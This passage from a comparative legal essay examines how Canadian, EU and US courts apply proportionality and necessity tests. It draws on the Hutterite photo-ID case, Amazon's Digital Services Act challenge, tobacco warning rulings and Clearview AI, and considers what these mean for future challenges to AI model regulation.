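Peter Hogg, the author of a standard work on Canadian constitutional law, had argued that final balancing was redundant. If an aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, and the law limits the right no more than necessary, he could not see how the law's effects could still be disproportionate. McLachlin answered with a point from Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court. A court takes the aim for granted at the earlier steps, and considers only at the last step whether achieving it is worth the harm to the right. In an extreme example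 that supports Barak, shooting shoplifters might be the only way to stop some thefts. Preventing theft is a proper aim, but no court should accept shooting people to achieve it.

McLachlin found that the photo rule's benefits outweighed its harms. Colony members could hire drivers or arrange other transport, and she saw no evidence that the expense would be prohibitive. In her view, they still had a meaningful choice about whether to follow their religion. Abella replied that self-sufficiency was part of that religion. Members drove to sell produce, fight fires and take the colony's 48 children and eight diabetics to medical appointments. She considered it a form of coercion to make them choose between giving up that independence and breaking a commandment.

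Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, had compared Germany and Canada in a 2007 article. German judges did most of their weighing openly in the last step of the proportionality test, while Canadian judges usually decided cases at minimal impairment. Grimm worried that judges who stop there may still compare the value of the right with the value of the law, but present the result as a technical finding about means. McLachlin's approach brought Canadian doctrine closer to Germany's. Abella went further and wanted to do most of the difficult weighing at the last step.

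LeBel objected to drawing such a sharp line. He thought both steps were meant to find a proper balance, and that a judge cannot assess alternatives without asking how much of the aim is worth achieving. His approach gives a claimant two chances to argue that a small loss of effectiveness is acceptable. But readers may find it harder to tell whether a law failed because a better one was available or because the judge thought its aim did not justify the burden it imposed.

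The change has affected how judges explain results more than the results themselves. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide current to December 2024, only one law had passed every earlier step in the Supreme Court and then failed at final balancing. That case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), concerned new restrictions on people convicted of sexual offences against children, which Parliament had also applied to people who offended before the restrictions took effect. The Court rejected the retrospective ban on contact with children because the government had shown too little benefit. It upheld a retrospective ban on internet use, partly because new technology had changed the risk to children. That reasoning could help a government that wants to regulate AI quickly.

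### Uncertain facts and religious exemptions

Choudhry argues that the main question since *Oakes* has been who should bear the risk when the facts are uncertain. If the government bore all of it, judges could block many sensible laws, because policy often depends on incomplete studies and educated guesses. But putting it all on the challenger would greatly weaken the Charter's requirement that limits be "demonstrably justified". The Court's compromise is to require a reasonable basis for the law, and in some cases to accept logic or a reasoned apprehension of harm where evidence is incomplete.

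Choudhry argues that the Court applies this compromise inconsistently. In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), it struck down a ban on publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a federal election campaign because the government had not proved that inaccurate polls misled many voters. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), it upheld limits on election spending by outside groups, although the majority admitted that the harm was difficult or impossible to measure.

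The Hutterite case produced the same disagreement. McLachlin wrote that few laws would pass if legislatures had to prove their benefits in advance. Abella, citing Choudhry's article, dismissed the claimed benefits as a "web of speculation". McLachlin had dissented in *Harper* because she found the alleged dangers speculative, so even one judge's approach to missing evidence can be hard to predict. The majority's best reply is that Alberta could explain exactly how a missing photograph would defeat the software, whereas in an earlier case about religious huts on apartment balconies, nobody had shown that the huts blocked an emergency exit.

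Other critics focused on religion. *The SCC's Distressing Decision in Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren*, a post on the legal blog TheCourt.ca, warned that some believers might have no guarantee of protection when their practices conflict with broad social legislation. The Alberta courts had taken a more protective approach by asking whether the province could accommodate the Hutterites without undue hardship. McLachlin thought that question suited an employer or a school dealing with one person. She argued that a legislature cannot adapt a general law to every sincere belief and often will not know in advance whom the law will affect.

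That reply is weaker here than in most cases, since Alberta knew exactly whom the rule would affect and had offered an exemption for decades. *Top Court Rejects Re-hearing of Alberta Hutterites Photo-ID Case* (Centre for Constitutional Studies, 2009) reports that the Supreme Court refused in October 2009 to rehear the case, without giving reasons, which left the colony no further recourse in the courts.

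Bredt and Pessione argue more radically from this history that one test cannot suit every Charter right, and that trying to make it do so has left the law diluted and unpredictable. They would develop a separate test for each right. Canadian courts already vary their approach somewhat between rights, for example by refusing to defer to Parliament on limits to the right to vote. But fully separate tests could bring back the American problem of having to decide which category a case belongs to before examining the reasons for the law. This would be especially difficult for AI models, which do not fit neatly into existing categories.

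### The power to override a ruling

In Canada, a law may stay in force even after a successful Charter challenge. Under section 33 of the Charter, Parliament or a provincial legislature can declare that a law will operate despite section 2 or sections 7 to 15. The declaration lasts up to five years, and the legislature can renew it. Within days of losing *Ford*, Quebec used this power to keep its French-only rule for outdoor signs.

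Section 33 does not apply to every right. A judge struck down Ontario's limits on political advertising by outside groups in the year before an election. The province passed the limits again in 2021 and used section 33 to block claims based on expression. In *Ontario v. Working Families Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court struck them down under section 3, the right to vote, which section 33 cannot override. The ruling was mainly about the meaning of that right and did not replace the minimal-impairment formula from the Hutterite case.

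An AI developer would most likely rely on section 2(b), which Parliament can override under section 33. Neither Congress nor the EU legislature has a comparable power to keep a law in force after a court finds that it violates a protected right. Using section 33 for an AI law would probably be controversial, and Parliament might prefer to pass a narrower law. But a developer that won in court could not be sure that the duty would end.

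## Amazon's challenge to platform duties and review under the EU Charter

The most natural ground for an AI provider to challenge an EU law is the freedom to conduct a business, but EU courts usually review limits on that freedom lightly. Amazon lost on this ground in November 2025 in its challenge to duties that the EU's Digital Services Act places on the largest online platforms. Like the AI Act's heavier duties, those duties depend on "systemic risk" and a numerical threshold, so the case is the closest available precedent.

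### What Article 52(1) requires

Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter, any limit on a right must first be authorised by a legal text that defines it clearly enough for people to foresee its effects. The AI Act plainly authorises the limits it imposes. A provider could argue that terms such as "state-of-the-art" are too vague, but EU courts accept general wording in technical fields if a company with good advisers can work out what it must do.

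The law must also respect the essence of the right. A law that destroys the core of a right fails however good its aim. The Court of Justice rarely finds such a violation, but in *Schrems* (2015) it held that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. For a business, the essence seems to be the ability to carry on the activity at all. A duty to test and document models leaves that ability intact, but a permanent ban on developing them might not.

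Next, the limit must "genuinely meet" an aim of general interest or the need to protect other people's rights. Hungary failed at this stage in *Commission v Hungary* (2020). It had required foreign universities to teach in their home country as well, which led the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. Hungary defended the rule as protection against fraud and threats to public order, but the Court of Justice found that Hungary had not given adequate evidence of either danger.

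Most cases depend on the remaining requirement, that the limit be necessary and proportionate. Article 52(1) does not specify how closely judges should check this, and in practice the level of scrutiny depends largely on which right the claimant invokes.

### Which rights an AI provider could invoke

The freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) includes a company's freedom to use its money and technology as it sees fit. A law limits that freedom if it may impose significant costs, force a company to reorganise or require complex technical solutions. A duty to test frontier models could do all three.

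Freedom of expression (Article 11) covers commercial information as well as political speech. A provider could rely on it if a duty affected what its model tells users or whether it may publish the weights. Article 13 protects scientific research, and a laboratory might argue that having to notify the Commission during training burdens its work. In the Hungarian case, the Court of Justice found a breach of Article 13 as well as Article 16. But that case concerned a university, and the AI Act already exempts models built solely for research. A company that trains a model to sell it would have a weaker claim.

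The right to property (Article 17) protects assets, and paperwork does not normally count as an interference with it. Article 7 protects private and family life, but EU judges also apply it to commercial activity, including confidential business information. A provider could therefore invoke Article 7 against a duty to disclose how it trained a model. Article 7 may be a stronger basis for a challenge than Article 16, because judges apply a stricter test under it.

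### Cattle hormones, football clips and phone records

The milder kind of review goes back to *Fedesa* (1990), a challenge to a ban on fattening farm animals with hormones. Makers and distributors of veterinary medicines argued that the ban had no scientific basis and that labels on meat would have been enough. The Court of Justice said that the legislature must choose the least onerous measure when several would work. But in agricultural policy, it would set a law aside only if the law was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim, and it allowed the legislature to prefer a ban to labels.

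*Sky Österreich* (2013) concerned a pay-television company that had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football. EU law required it to let other broadcasters show clips of up to 90 seconds in news programmes, and to charge them no more than the extra cost of giving them access to the signal. Sky wanted the other broadcasters to contribute to what it had paid for the rights. Sky lost, but the Court of Justice reviewed the rule more closely than it had reviewed the one in *Fedesa*. The Court held that public authorities may limit the freedom to conduct a business in many ways, but it still went through each step of proportionality review. It considered higher compensation as an alternative, and rejected it because the price might discourage some broadcasters from reporting on the matches.

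A year later, in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the same court applied a much stricter standard. A 2006 directive had made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for between six months and two years, for police to use against serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court of Justice reasoned that the legislature has less discretion when a law seriously interferes with an important right, and that the directive could make people feel constantly watched. It accepted that the records were useful to the police. But the directive covered people with no link to any crime, set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand. The Court therefore found that the directive went beyond what was strictly necessary and declared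 all of it invalid.

An American court might have upheld a similar law, since the US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial. The claim that EU review is more deferential therefore holds much better for economic regulation than for mass collection of personal data.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has sometimes applied even less strict review. It is not an EU court, but under Article 52(3) of the EU Charter its case law sets a minimum for rights that the Charter shares with the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the court voted nine to eight to uphold a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban had kept an animal rights group from broadcasting an advertisement about the treatment of primates. The majority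 held that the main issue was whether Parliament had stayed within its discretion when it balanced the interests, rather than whether it could have passed a less restrictive general rule. The majority gave weight to the long debate in Parliament and to careful review by British courts.

American judges would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to such a ban and ask the question that the majority put aside. EU judges could not dismiss that question so openly, because necessity is part of Article 52(1). But Amazon's case shows that the necessity requirement can make little difference in practice.

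### The duties Amazon attacked

The Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties to platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), Amazon did not dispute that its store had passed this threshold, but argued that the threshold was unlawful because it subjected online marketplaces to duties meant for other services.

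A designated platform must assess systemic risks and may have to change its service to reduce them. It must pay for an independent audit, offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and publish a searchable repository of the advertisements it shows. It must also give approved researchers access to data, set up an internal compliance function, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission an annual supervisory fee. The judges readily accepted that these duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business.

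Amazon's main argument was that marketplaces pose no systemic risk. It reasoned that banks form a connected system in which one failure can cause others, whereas one online shop's problems do not spread to another. The General Court of the European Union replied that the legislature was concerned with risks to society that could affect a large part of the EU's population, so it did not matter whether platforms formed a system.

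Amazon also argued that reviews and advertisements on its site were mostly about products, so they posed no danger to elections or public health. The judges noted that Amazon's terms for advertisers banned political campaigning, misleading content and images of children in danger, which suggested that users might otherwise post such material. Amazon also admitted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces, though it thought smaller marketplaces were more likely to sell them.

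An AI provider could face the same difficulty. Several leading developers publish policies for handling models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a government lawyer could cite those policies as evidence that the risk is real.

### Why Amazon's alternatives failed

The judges held that consumer protection involves political, economic and social choices, so they would find a breach of Article 16 only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate. They concluded that Amazon could not win merely by showing that the legislature could have chosen something less restrictive. Necessity is therefore hardly a separate step in the proportionality test. Under American strict scrutiny, showing that a less restrictive option existed could decide the case.

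The General Court of the European Union nevertheless considered Amazon's alternatives. The simplest was to exclude marketplaces and apply the duties only to services that typically cause systemic risks. The court had already found that marketplaces could cause such risks, so it reasoned that excluding them would make the law less effective.

Amazon and a German trade association also proposed selecting platforms more individually. The Commission could have assessed each platform's social and economic effects, or the law could have created a presumption, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for companies that control access to large digital markets. The Commission had considered case-by-case criteria before it proposed the law, and thought they would create legal uncertainty and make designation slower and more expensive. Amazon replied that the law covered few platforms, so the extra work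 would be modest compared with what designation cost each company. The judges found it sufficient that the alternative would delay the duties and use some of the Commission's resources, and did not weigh the extra work against the cost to companies.

This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Individual assessment almost always takes longer than applying a numerical threshold, so if delay and administrative expense are enough to rule out an alternative, courts will nearly always uphold the threshold. The reasoning would have been more persuasive if the judges had asked how long the delay would be and how much harm might occur in the meantime.

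Amazon's narrowest proposal was to open the advertising repository only to researchers and authorities. The judges answered that public access lets consumers learn why they see certain advertisements, and lets journalists and consumer groups look for illegal or harmful ones. That is a sound reason to think the alternative would work less well, but a Canadian judge could still ask whether this limited access would achieve the aim in a real and substantial manner.

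Amazon also had trouble proving its costs. It complained of complex changes to its computer systems but gave no estimate of their cost. It relied on an economic study to show that the repository would drive advertisers away, but that study drew on another from 1953, and the judges doubted that this applied to online platforms. The missing data counted against the company, whereas in *Playboy* missing data had counted against the American government.

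Amazon also criticised the Commission's impact assessment for underestimating the costs. The judges cited *Lithuania and Others v Parliament and Council* (2024), in which the Court of Justice had held that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and is not bound by one. But the legislature still needs a factual basis for its choices, even when courts defer to them. In the same judgment, the Court of Justice annulled a rule that made haulage companies bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks, because the Parliament and the Council had not shown that they had enough information to judge whether it was proportionate.

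### How closely the court looked under each right

| Charter right | What Amazon attacked | How closely the judges looked |
|---|---|---|
| Business (Article 16) | All the duties | Only for a manifestly inappropriate measure |
| Property (Article 17) | All the duties | Briefly, since administrative burdens do not take property away |
| Equal treatment (Article 20) | The threshold and the types of company covered | Only for an arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate distinction |
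| Expression (Article 11) | Recommendations without profiling | With some leeway for the legislature, because the expression was commercial |
| Private life (Article 7) | The advertising repository and researchers' access to data | For strict necessity, followed by final balancing |

On equal treatment, Amazon argued that extra duties on large marketplaces made no sense because they police their sellers better than small ones do. The judges replied that effective past checks do not rule out future harm as long as the platform still reaches so many people. An AI provider with a clean safety record would probably get the same answer.

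The judges accepted that the rule on recommendations limited Amazon's expression by restricting how it could present products. They upheld the rule because customers could still choose recommendations based on profiling, and because the legislature had weighed Amazon's commercial expression against consumer protection. A duty that changed how a chatbot discusses politics would be harder to defend on this basis, since the leeway the judges gave the legislature depended on the commercial setting.

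The judges reviewed the repository duty under both Article 16 and Article 7, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Under Article 7, they asked whether other means, less harmful to confidentiality, could reasonably achieve the aim equally well, and answered by referring back to their Article 16 reasoning about researchers and authorities. They then balanced the interests, noting that advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue and that the repository would not reveal how successful each advertisement had been.

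The stricter formula did not change the result, partly because Amazon offered no further alternative to the repository and none to the researchers' access. The judges also said the law may interfere more with business secrets than with a person's private life. A provider with stronger evidence might do better, especially if it had to publish information that competitors could use.

### Zalando, Technius and the appeals

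Other companies have mostly argued about how to count users. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the Digital Services Act. Zalando lost its case in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* explains that the Commission was entitled to count all of Zalando's users because the company could not separate those who saw other sellers' goods from those who did not. The total was more than 83 million, according to eucrim's *GC*. The judges also rejected Zalando's arguments about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

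Technius, which runs the pornography site Stripchat, lost its challenge to its designation under the Digital Services Act on 14 October 2026. It claimed 31.8 million monthly users, while the Commission put the figure at about 62 million. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* says the gap arose because Technius excluded visitors who left the site almost at once. The General Court accepted the Commission's method. The Commission had already withdrawn the designation in 2025, but Technius wanted it annulled from the start, as Brandstätter (2025) reported. The official summary, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), lists legal certainty, equal treatment, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard, but not the freedom to conduct a business. The case therefore probably adds little to *Amazon* on that right.

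Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists appeals by both Zalando and Amazon as pending before the Court of Justice in October 2026. One of Zalando's six grounds is that the General Court reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). The Commission has also appealed in Amazon's case, even though it won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge the law's provisions in this way, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). A ruling on that point could affect how an AI provider gets to court. The Court of Justice could also replace the reasoning on less restrictive measures, so any forecast based on *Amazon* is provisional.

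### From counting users to counting computation

If the judgment's reasoning stands, much of it would apply to the AI Act. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, argues that the platform duties resemble EU financial supervision. In both areas, the law selects companies whose size lets them do great harm, makes them act before harm occurs, and leaves the legislature wide discretion. The DSA Observatory, a research project on the Digital Services Act, sees the judgment as a break with financial law because the judges did not require platforms to be interconnected. Stanescu replies that the judges rejected only that one comparison with financial law. Both accept that systemic risk can exist without a connected system, so an AI provider would gain little by arguing that its model's failures would not spread to other models.

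The thresholds differ more, because the number of users directly measures how many people a platform's failures could reach, while computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. The judges in *Amazon* relied heavily on the number of users. If one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations using old methods, and another uses better methods to get a more dangerous model from 5 × 10^24, the AI Act's presumption would apply only to the first. A user threshold can also cover a harmless service, but a platform with 50 million users always reaches more people than one with 40 million.

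The chance to rebut the presumption and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly make up for this weakness. Amazon had proposed a presumption as its milder alternative, so an AI provider would have to propose something milder still. The provider may also have a better case against the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal than against the law itself. In 2026 the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Facebook Marketplace under the Digital Markets Act because the Commission had not justified it adequately. Desmarais and Hajdari (2026), in *EU court partially sides with Meta*, call the ruling largely procedural, since the Commission had withdrawn the designation a year earlier. Still, the ruling suggests that judges who defer to a threshold may look more carefully at how the Commission answers one company's evidence.

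A provider that challenged the AI Act itself would probably cite the lorry case. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, so the original impact assessment did not examine the model duties or the computing threshold. To defend them, the two institutions would have to point to other information they had when they adopted the Act in 2024. They might also rely on the precautionary principle, which allows action before the science is certain but still requires some evidence.

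The aim of preventing mass-casualty attacks would help the government, because it is at least as important as consumer protection. But the burden could be heavier than Amazon's, because a provider may have to delay a release until it has tested the model, whereas Amazon could keep selling while it assessed its risks. Under current case law, a challenge to Article 55 of the AI Act based on the freedom to conduct a business would probably fail, unless the duty in practice kept models off the market for long periods. Courts would examine a narrower claim about trade secrets or expression more closely.

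OpenAI now has to deal with both thresholds. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the designation to affect both AI companies' products and the EU's own rulebook. OpenAI could now argue that the platform duties are a less onerous alternative to the model duties, since it already has to assess the risks of its service.

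Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that builds a model into a designated platform or search engine is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might pose such a risk, as easily through another company's product as through ChatGPT. A court following *Amazon* would therefore probably find that the platform duties alone would not protect the public equally well.

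## Tobacco warnings under all three systems

Courts in Canada, the EU and the United States have all ruled on laws that make tobacco companies print large health warnings on cigarette packs. The laws were not identical, and governments defended them with different evidence. Still, comparing these rulings is a better test of whether the choice of framework changes the outcome than comparing cases on different subjects, such as a Canadian case about driver's licences and an American one about pornography.

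### Canada's advertising ban

Canada's Tobacco Products Control Act of 1988 banned tobacco advertising in Canadian media. It also required health warnings on packs, such as "Smoking can kill you", and barred manufacturers from attributing them to the government. Apart from the warnings, a list of toxic constituents and a few other legally required marks, a pack could carry only names and trade marks. Two manufacturers argued that these rules violated their freedom of expression, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in their favour, five to four, in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995).

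The government had trouble showing that the advertising ban would reduce smoking. Its only direct scientific evidence was a New Zealand report on advertising restrictions in 33 countries. An expert vouched for the report, but the trial judge found serious errors in its methods. Justice McLachlin, who wrote the leading opinion, still accepted as a matter of logic that some advertising increases smoking. A market study for Imperial Tobacco had discussed expanding the market or at least slowing its decline. She also thought it common sense that "lifestyle" advertising, which links a product to an attractive way of life, might keep smokers from quitting. But she rejected a separate ban on putting tobacco logos on other goods, because she could not see how a logo on a cigarette lighter would make anyone smoke more.

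The advertising ban failed the minimal impairment test. McLachlin listed several milder measures she would have accepted, including a ban on lifestyle advertising only, a ban on advertising aimed at children and adolescents, and warning labels with no advertising ban. The government offered no evidence that these measures would work less well than a total ban. It had carried out at least one study of the alternatives, but refused to disclose that study and about 500 other documents. McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the results undermined the government's case.

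McLachlin rejected the warnings for a similar reason. The companies wanted to attribute them to a public authority, as American packs attributed theirs to the Surgeon General, and she held that the government had not shown why attribution would make them less effective. This was a little unfair to the government. Her reasons on the warnings do not mention an expert report from the trial, cited in Justice Gérard La Forest's dissent, which concluded that attributed warnings would deter adolescents less because adolescents tend to disregard authority figures.

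La Forest also argued that the importance of public health and the low value of tobacco advertising justified a lighter review. McLachlin replied that he was moving the final balancing into an earlier step, and that the government still had to show it had limited the right no more than necessary. Justice Frank Iacobucci, who agreed with her on most points, wrote that if the evidence does not show whether a partial ban would work as well as a total one, Parliament must choose the partial ban. This is very close to the American rule in *Playboy* that free expression prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced.

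### The redrafted law

Iacobucci also described measures he would have upheld, such as attributed warnings and limits on lifestyle advertising. Parliament took much the same approach in the Tobacco Act of 1997. Companies could advertise facts about their products and brands in some places, such as publications with at least 85% adult readers, but they could not use lifestyle advertising or anything likely to appeal to young people. New regulations later raised the minimum size of warnings from 33% to 50% of a pack's main surfaces and let companies attribute them to Health Canada.

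In *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new rules. McLachlin wrote that a law deserves neither more nor less deference because it responds to a court ruling. The evidence had changed as well as the law. The trial judge had found that smoking killed about 45,000 Canadians a year, that most smokers started between the ages of 13 and 16, and that advertising helped to recruit them. Canada had also ratified a World Health Organization treaty on tobacco control, which called for a comprehensive ban on tobacco promotion wherever a country's constitution allowed one.

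The evidence on warning size was more modest. McLachlin relied on a finding that bigger warnings "may have a greater effect", and on the fact that manufacturers had treated the increase as a threat and planned to counter it. Several other countries required warnings at least as large. She did not ask how many fewer people would smoke if warnings covered 50% of the pack instead of 33%. She also wrote that Parliament need not choose a less effective alternative, which is harder on challengers than the rule she gave two years later in the Hutterite case.

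The Court avoided one constitutional problem by interpreting the law narrowly. Read literally, the Act might have stopped tobacco companies from publishing scientific research they had paid for, and McLachlin thought such a ban would be difficult to justify. She therefore read "promotion" as commercial promotion aimed at consumers, which left legitimate research outside the ban. A Canadian court could treat an ambiguous AI law the same way, for example by reading a rule on releasing models to exclude research papers about them.

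### Photographs on 65% of the pack

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 went further than Canada's rules by requiring a written warning and a colour photograph to cover 65% of the front and back of each pack. Tobacco companies challenged the directive in England, and the High Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether it was valid. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court of Justice applied the lenient "manifestly inappropriate" standard that Amazon later faced.

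The challengers said that 65% was arbitrary and that the tobacco treaty's recommendations could not justify it. The treaty recommends that warnings cover 50% or more of a pack's main surfaces. The judges answered that the treaty's guidelines advise countries to cover as much of those surfaces as possible, because larger warnings work better. They also thought the remaining space was enough for product information. They did not ask how much more effective 65% would be than 50%. The same reasoning would support 75% or 80%, so in practice any limit would have to come from the final balancing step.

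The companies also proposed a less restrictive alternative to a wider group of packaging rules, which fixed the position of warnings, the shape of packs and the minimum number of cigarettes in each. They suggested requiring only that warnings be fully visible and not distorted by the shape of the pack. The judges rejected this because the directive also aimed to improve the EU's internal market, and the alternative would not remove differences between national packaging laws. An alternative could therefore protect health equally well and still be rejected. The AI Act also aims to improve the internal market, so judges would probably also reject a provider's proposal to leave model testing to national governments. The provider would do better to propose a lighter duty that applied throughout the EU.

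The judges applied Article 11 of the EU Charter, which protects freedom of expression, to a separate ban rather than to the 65% rule. That ban covers label claims such as "natural" or "light", which can suggest that a product is less harmful. The judges upheld it even for accurate claims, and held that extra warnings would protect consumers less effectively. They wrote that health outweighed the companies' commercial interests in an area of "proven harmfulness".

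The court had more figures when it reviewed the directive's ban on menthol and other flavours. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected the ban to reduce cigarette consumption by 0.5% to 0.8% over five years. The judges cited this small fall as a sign that the ban would do only limited economic harm. They also noted that producers of the best-selling flavours had until 2020 to adapt. The legislature could not defend the AI Act's duties concerning AI models in quite this way, since the Commission did not examine those duties in its original impact assessment.

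### Graphic warnings in American courts

In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require graphic warnings on the top half of the front and back of cigarette packs. One federal appeals court upheld the statute in 2012, but later that year another, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the FDA's first set of images, which came with the phone number of a quitline. It applied *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech. The Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026) explains that the FDA had said it aimed to reduce the number of smokers but had not shown that the images would directly advance that aim.

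The FDA spent more than seven years preparing a new proposal with new images, and tested the new warnings in two quantitative studies. When it issued the final rule in 2020, it said the purpose was now to improve public understanding of the risks rather than to reduce smoking. Better understanding is much easier to prove, because researchers can measure whether people learn something from a warning in a single study, but finding out whether it makes them quit could take years.

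A Texas judge struck down the new rule in 2022 on First Amendment grounds. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that filed a brief for the FDA, the industry wanted disclosure requirements to be allowed only if they were the least restrictive alternative. The Fifth Circuit (2024) reversed, holding that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial and therefore applying the milder *Zauderer* test for compelled commercial disclosures. 600 Camp's *No, Big Tobacco* (2024) reports that the court found that images can be factual. R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) called the images provocative and misleading, and pointed out that other appeals courts had found far smaller warnings unduly burdensome. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

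Tushnet (2024), in *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings*, wrote that such a ruling would have seemed unlikely five years earlier.

The FDA's rule requiring images on cigarette packs survived a constitutional challenge, but courts have blocked it on other grounds. In 2025 a federal judge in Georgia set aside the rule because the FDA had not disclosed key data during the public comment period. That ruling is under appeal. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit kept the rule on hold in the Texas case because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA was requiring eleven. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), no graphic warnings are currently mandatory in the United States, 17 years after Congress asked for them.

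### Comparing the results

| Ruling | Measure | Standard | Evidence the judges demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1995 | Total advertising ban and unattributed warnings | *Oakes* test | Proof that a partial ban or attributed warnings would work less well | Struck down, 5–4 |
| Canada, 2007 | Partial advertising ban and attributed warnings on 50% of the pack | *Oakes* test | For the warnings, evidence that larger ones may work better | Upheld, 9–0 |
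| EU, 2016 | Picture warnings on 65% of the pack | Manifestly inappropriate | Treaty guidelines saying that larger warnings work better | Upheld |
| D.C. Circuit, 2012 | Picture warnings on 50% of the pack, with a quitting helpline | Intermediate scrutiny | Proof that the images would directly help to reduce smoking | Struck down |
| Fifth Circuit, 2024 | Revised picture warnings on 50% of the pack | Milder test for factual commercial disclosures | Grounds for finding the warnings factual, uncontroversial, justified and not unduly burdensome | Upheld, but other legal defects still block the rule |

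The results vary as much within Canada and the United States as between the three systems. Canadian courts applied the same test twice and reached opposite results because both the law and the evidence had changed. In the United States, the two appeals courts applied different tests, but by the second case the FDA had also chosen an aim it could prove the warnings served. The EU ruling does fit the claim that European review is more deferential, since the judges accepted a general statement about larger warnings as support for a precise figure for their size.

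Neither appeals court applied strict scrutiny, so the cases don't show how a warning law would fare under the American least-restrictive-means test. They do suggest that a government may find a duty easier to defend in the United States than Canada found its law in 1995, if American judges treat the duty as factual commercial disclosure.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

Courts in the tobacco cases knew that smoking kills. Besides the Canadian figure of 45,000 deaths a year, the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) puts American deaths at almost 500,000 a year. McLachlin was willing to use logic where science could not measure an effect, but only to connect advertising with smoking, not to establish the harm smoking causes. A government defending a duty to test AI models would have to rely on forecasts of a catastrophe that has not happened.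 A judge would have to accept one uncertain claim that a model could cause mass harm and another that testing would prevent it.

AI models are also useful in ways that cigarettes are not, so delaying their release would count for more in final balancing. But a testing duty limits much less expression than a total advertising ban, and it does not make a company print a government message on its product.

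Proof of danger might not be enough. Canada lost in 1995, even though tobacco was plainly deadly, because it did not show why milder measures would work less well. A government with strong evidence that a model could help terrorists would still need to explain why a milder measure, such as voluntary testing, would protect the public less well. Some of that evidence would probably be secret, for security or commercial reasons. If the government withheld it from the court, the judges might draw the same inference that McLachlin drew from the missing study. An American agency that kept its data from the public while writing a rule could lose in court, as the FDA did in Georgia.

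A government that lost could try again with a narrower law, as Canada did. If a court struck down a testing duty for covering too many models, for example, the legislature could limit it to those that had shown dangerous abilities in a short preliminary test. But Canada took two years to pass its new tobacco law, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Iacobucci wanted to keep the old tobacco law in force for a year so that companies could not advertise freely while Parliament redrafted it, but the majority struck down the main provisions immediately. Whether a court delays its ruling's effect would matter more for AI, because a company can stop running an advertisement, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

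## Clearview AI's free-expression defence in Canada, Illinois and Europe

A Canadian court has applied the minimal-impairment step to an American AI company, Clearview AI, which won that part of the case. Clearview sells a search engine for faces. It collects photographs from public websites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube without asking the people in them for consent, measures each face, and stores the measurements with a link to the page. A police officer can upload a still from a security camera and see the stored photographs that match. The collection grew from about three billion images to 30 billion by 2023, according to Justice Iyer (2026) in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*.

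The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began a joint investigation of Clearview in early 2020, and the company left the Canadian market during the investigation. In February 2021 the commissioners reported that Clearview had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions. Clearview refused to delete Canadians' images or stop collecting them, so in December 2021 Alberta's commissioner ordered it to do both, and to stop offering its service in the province. British Columbia's commissioner made a similar order, but required only "best efforts" to stop collecting images and to delete those already collected.

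### Whether a bot can express anything

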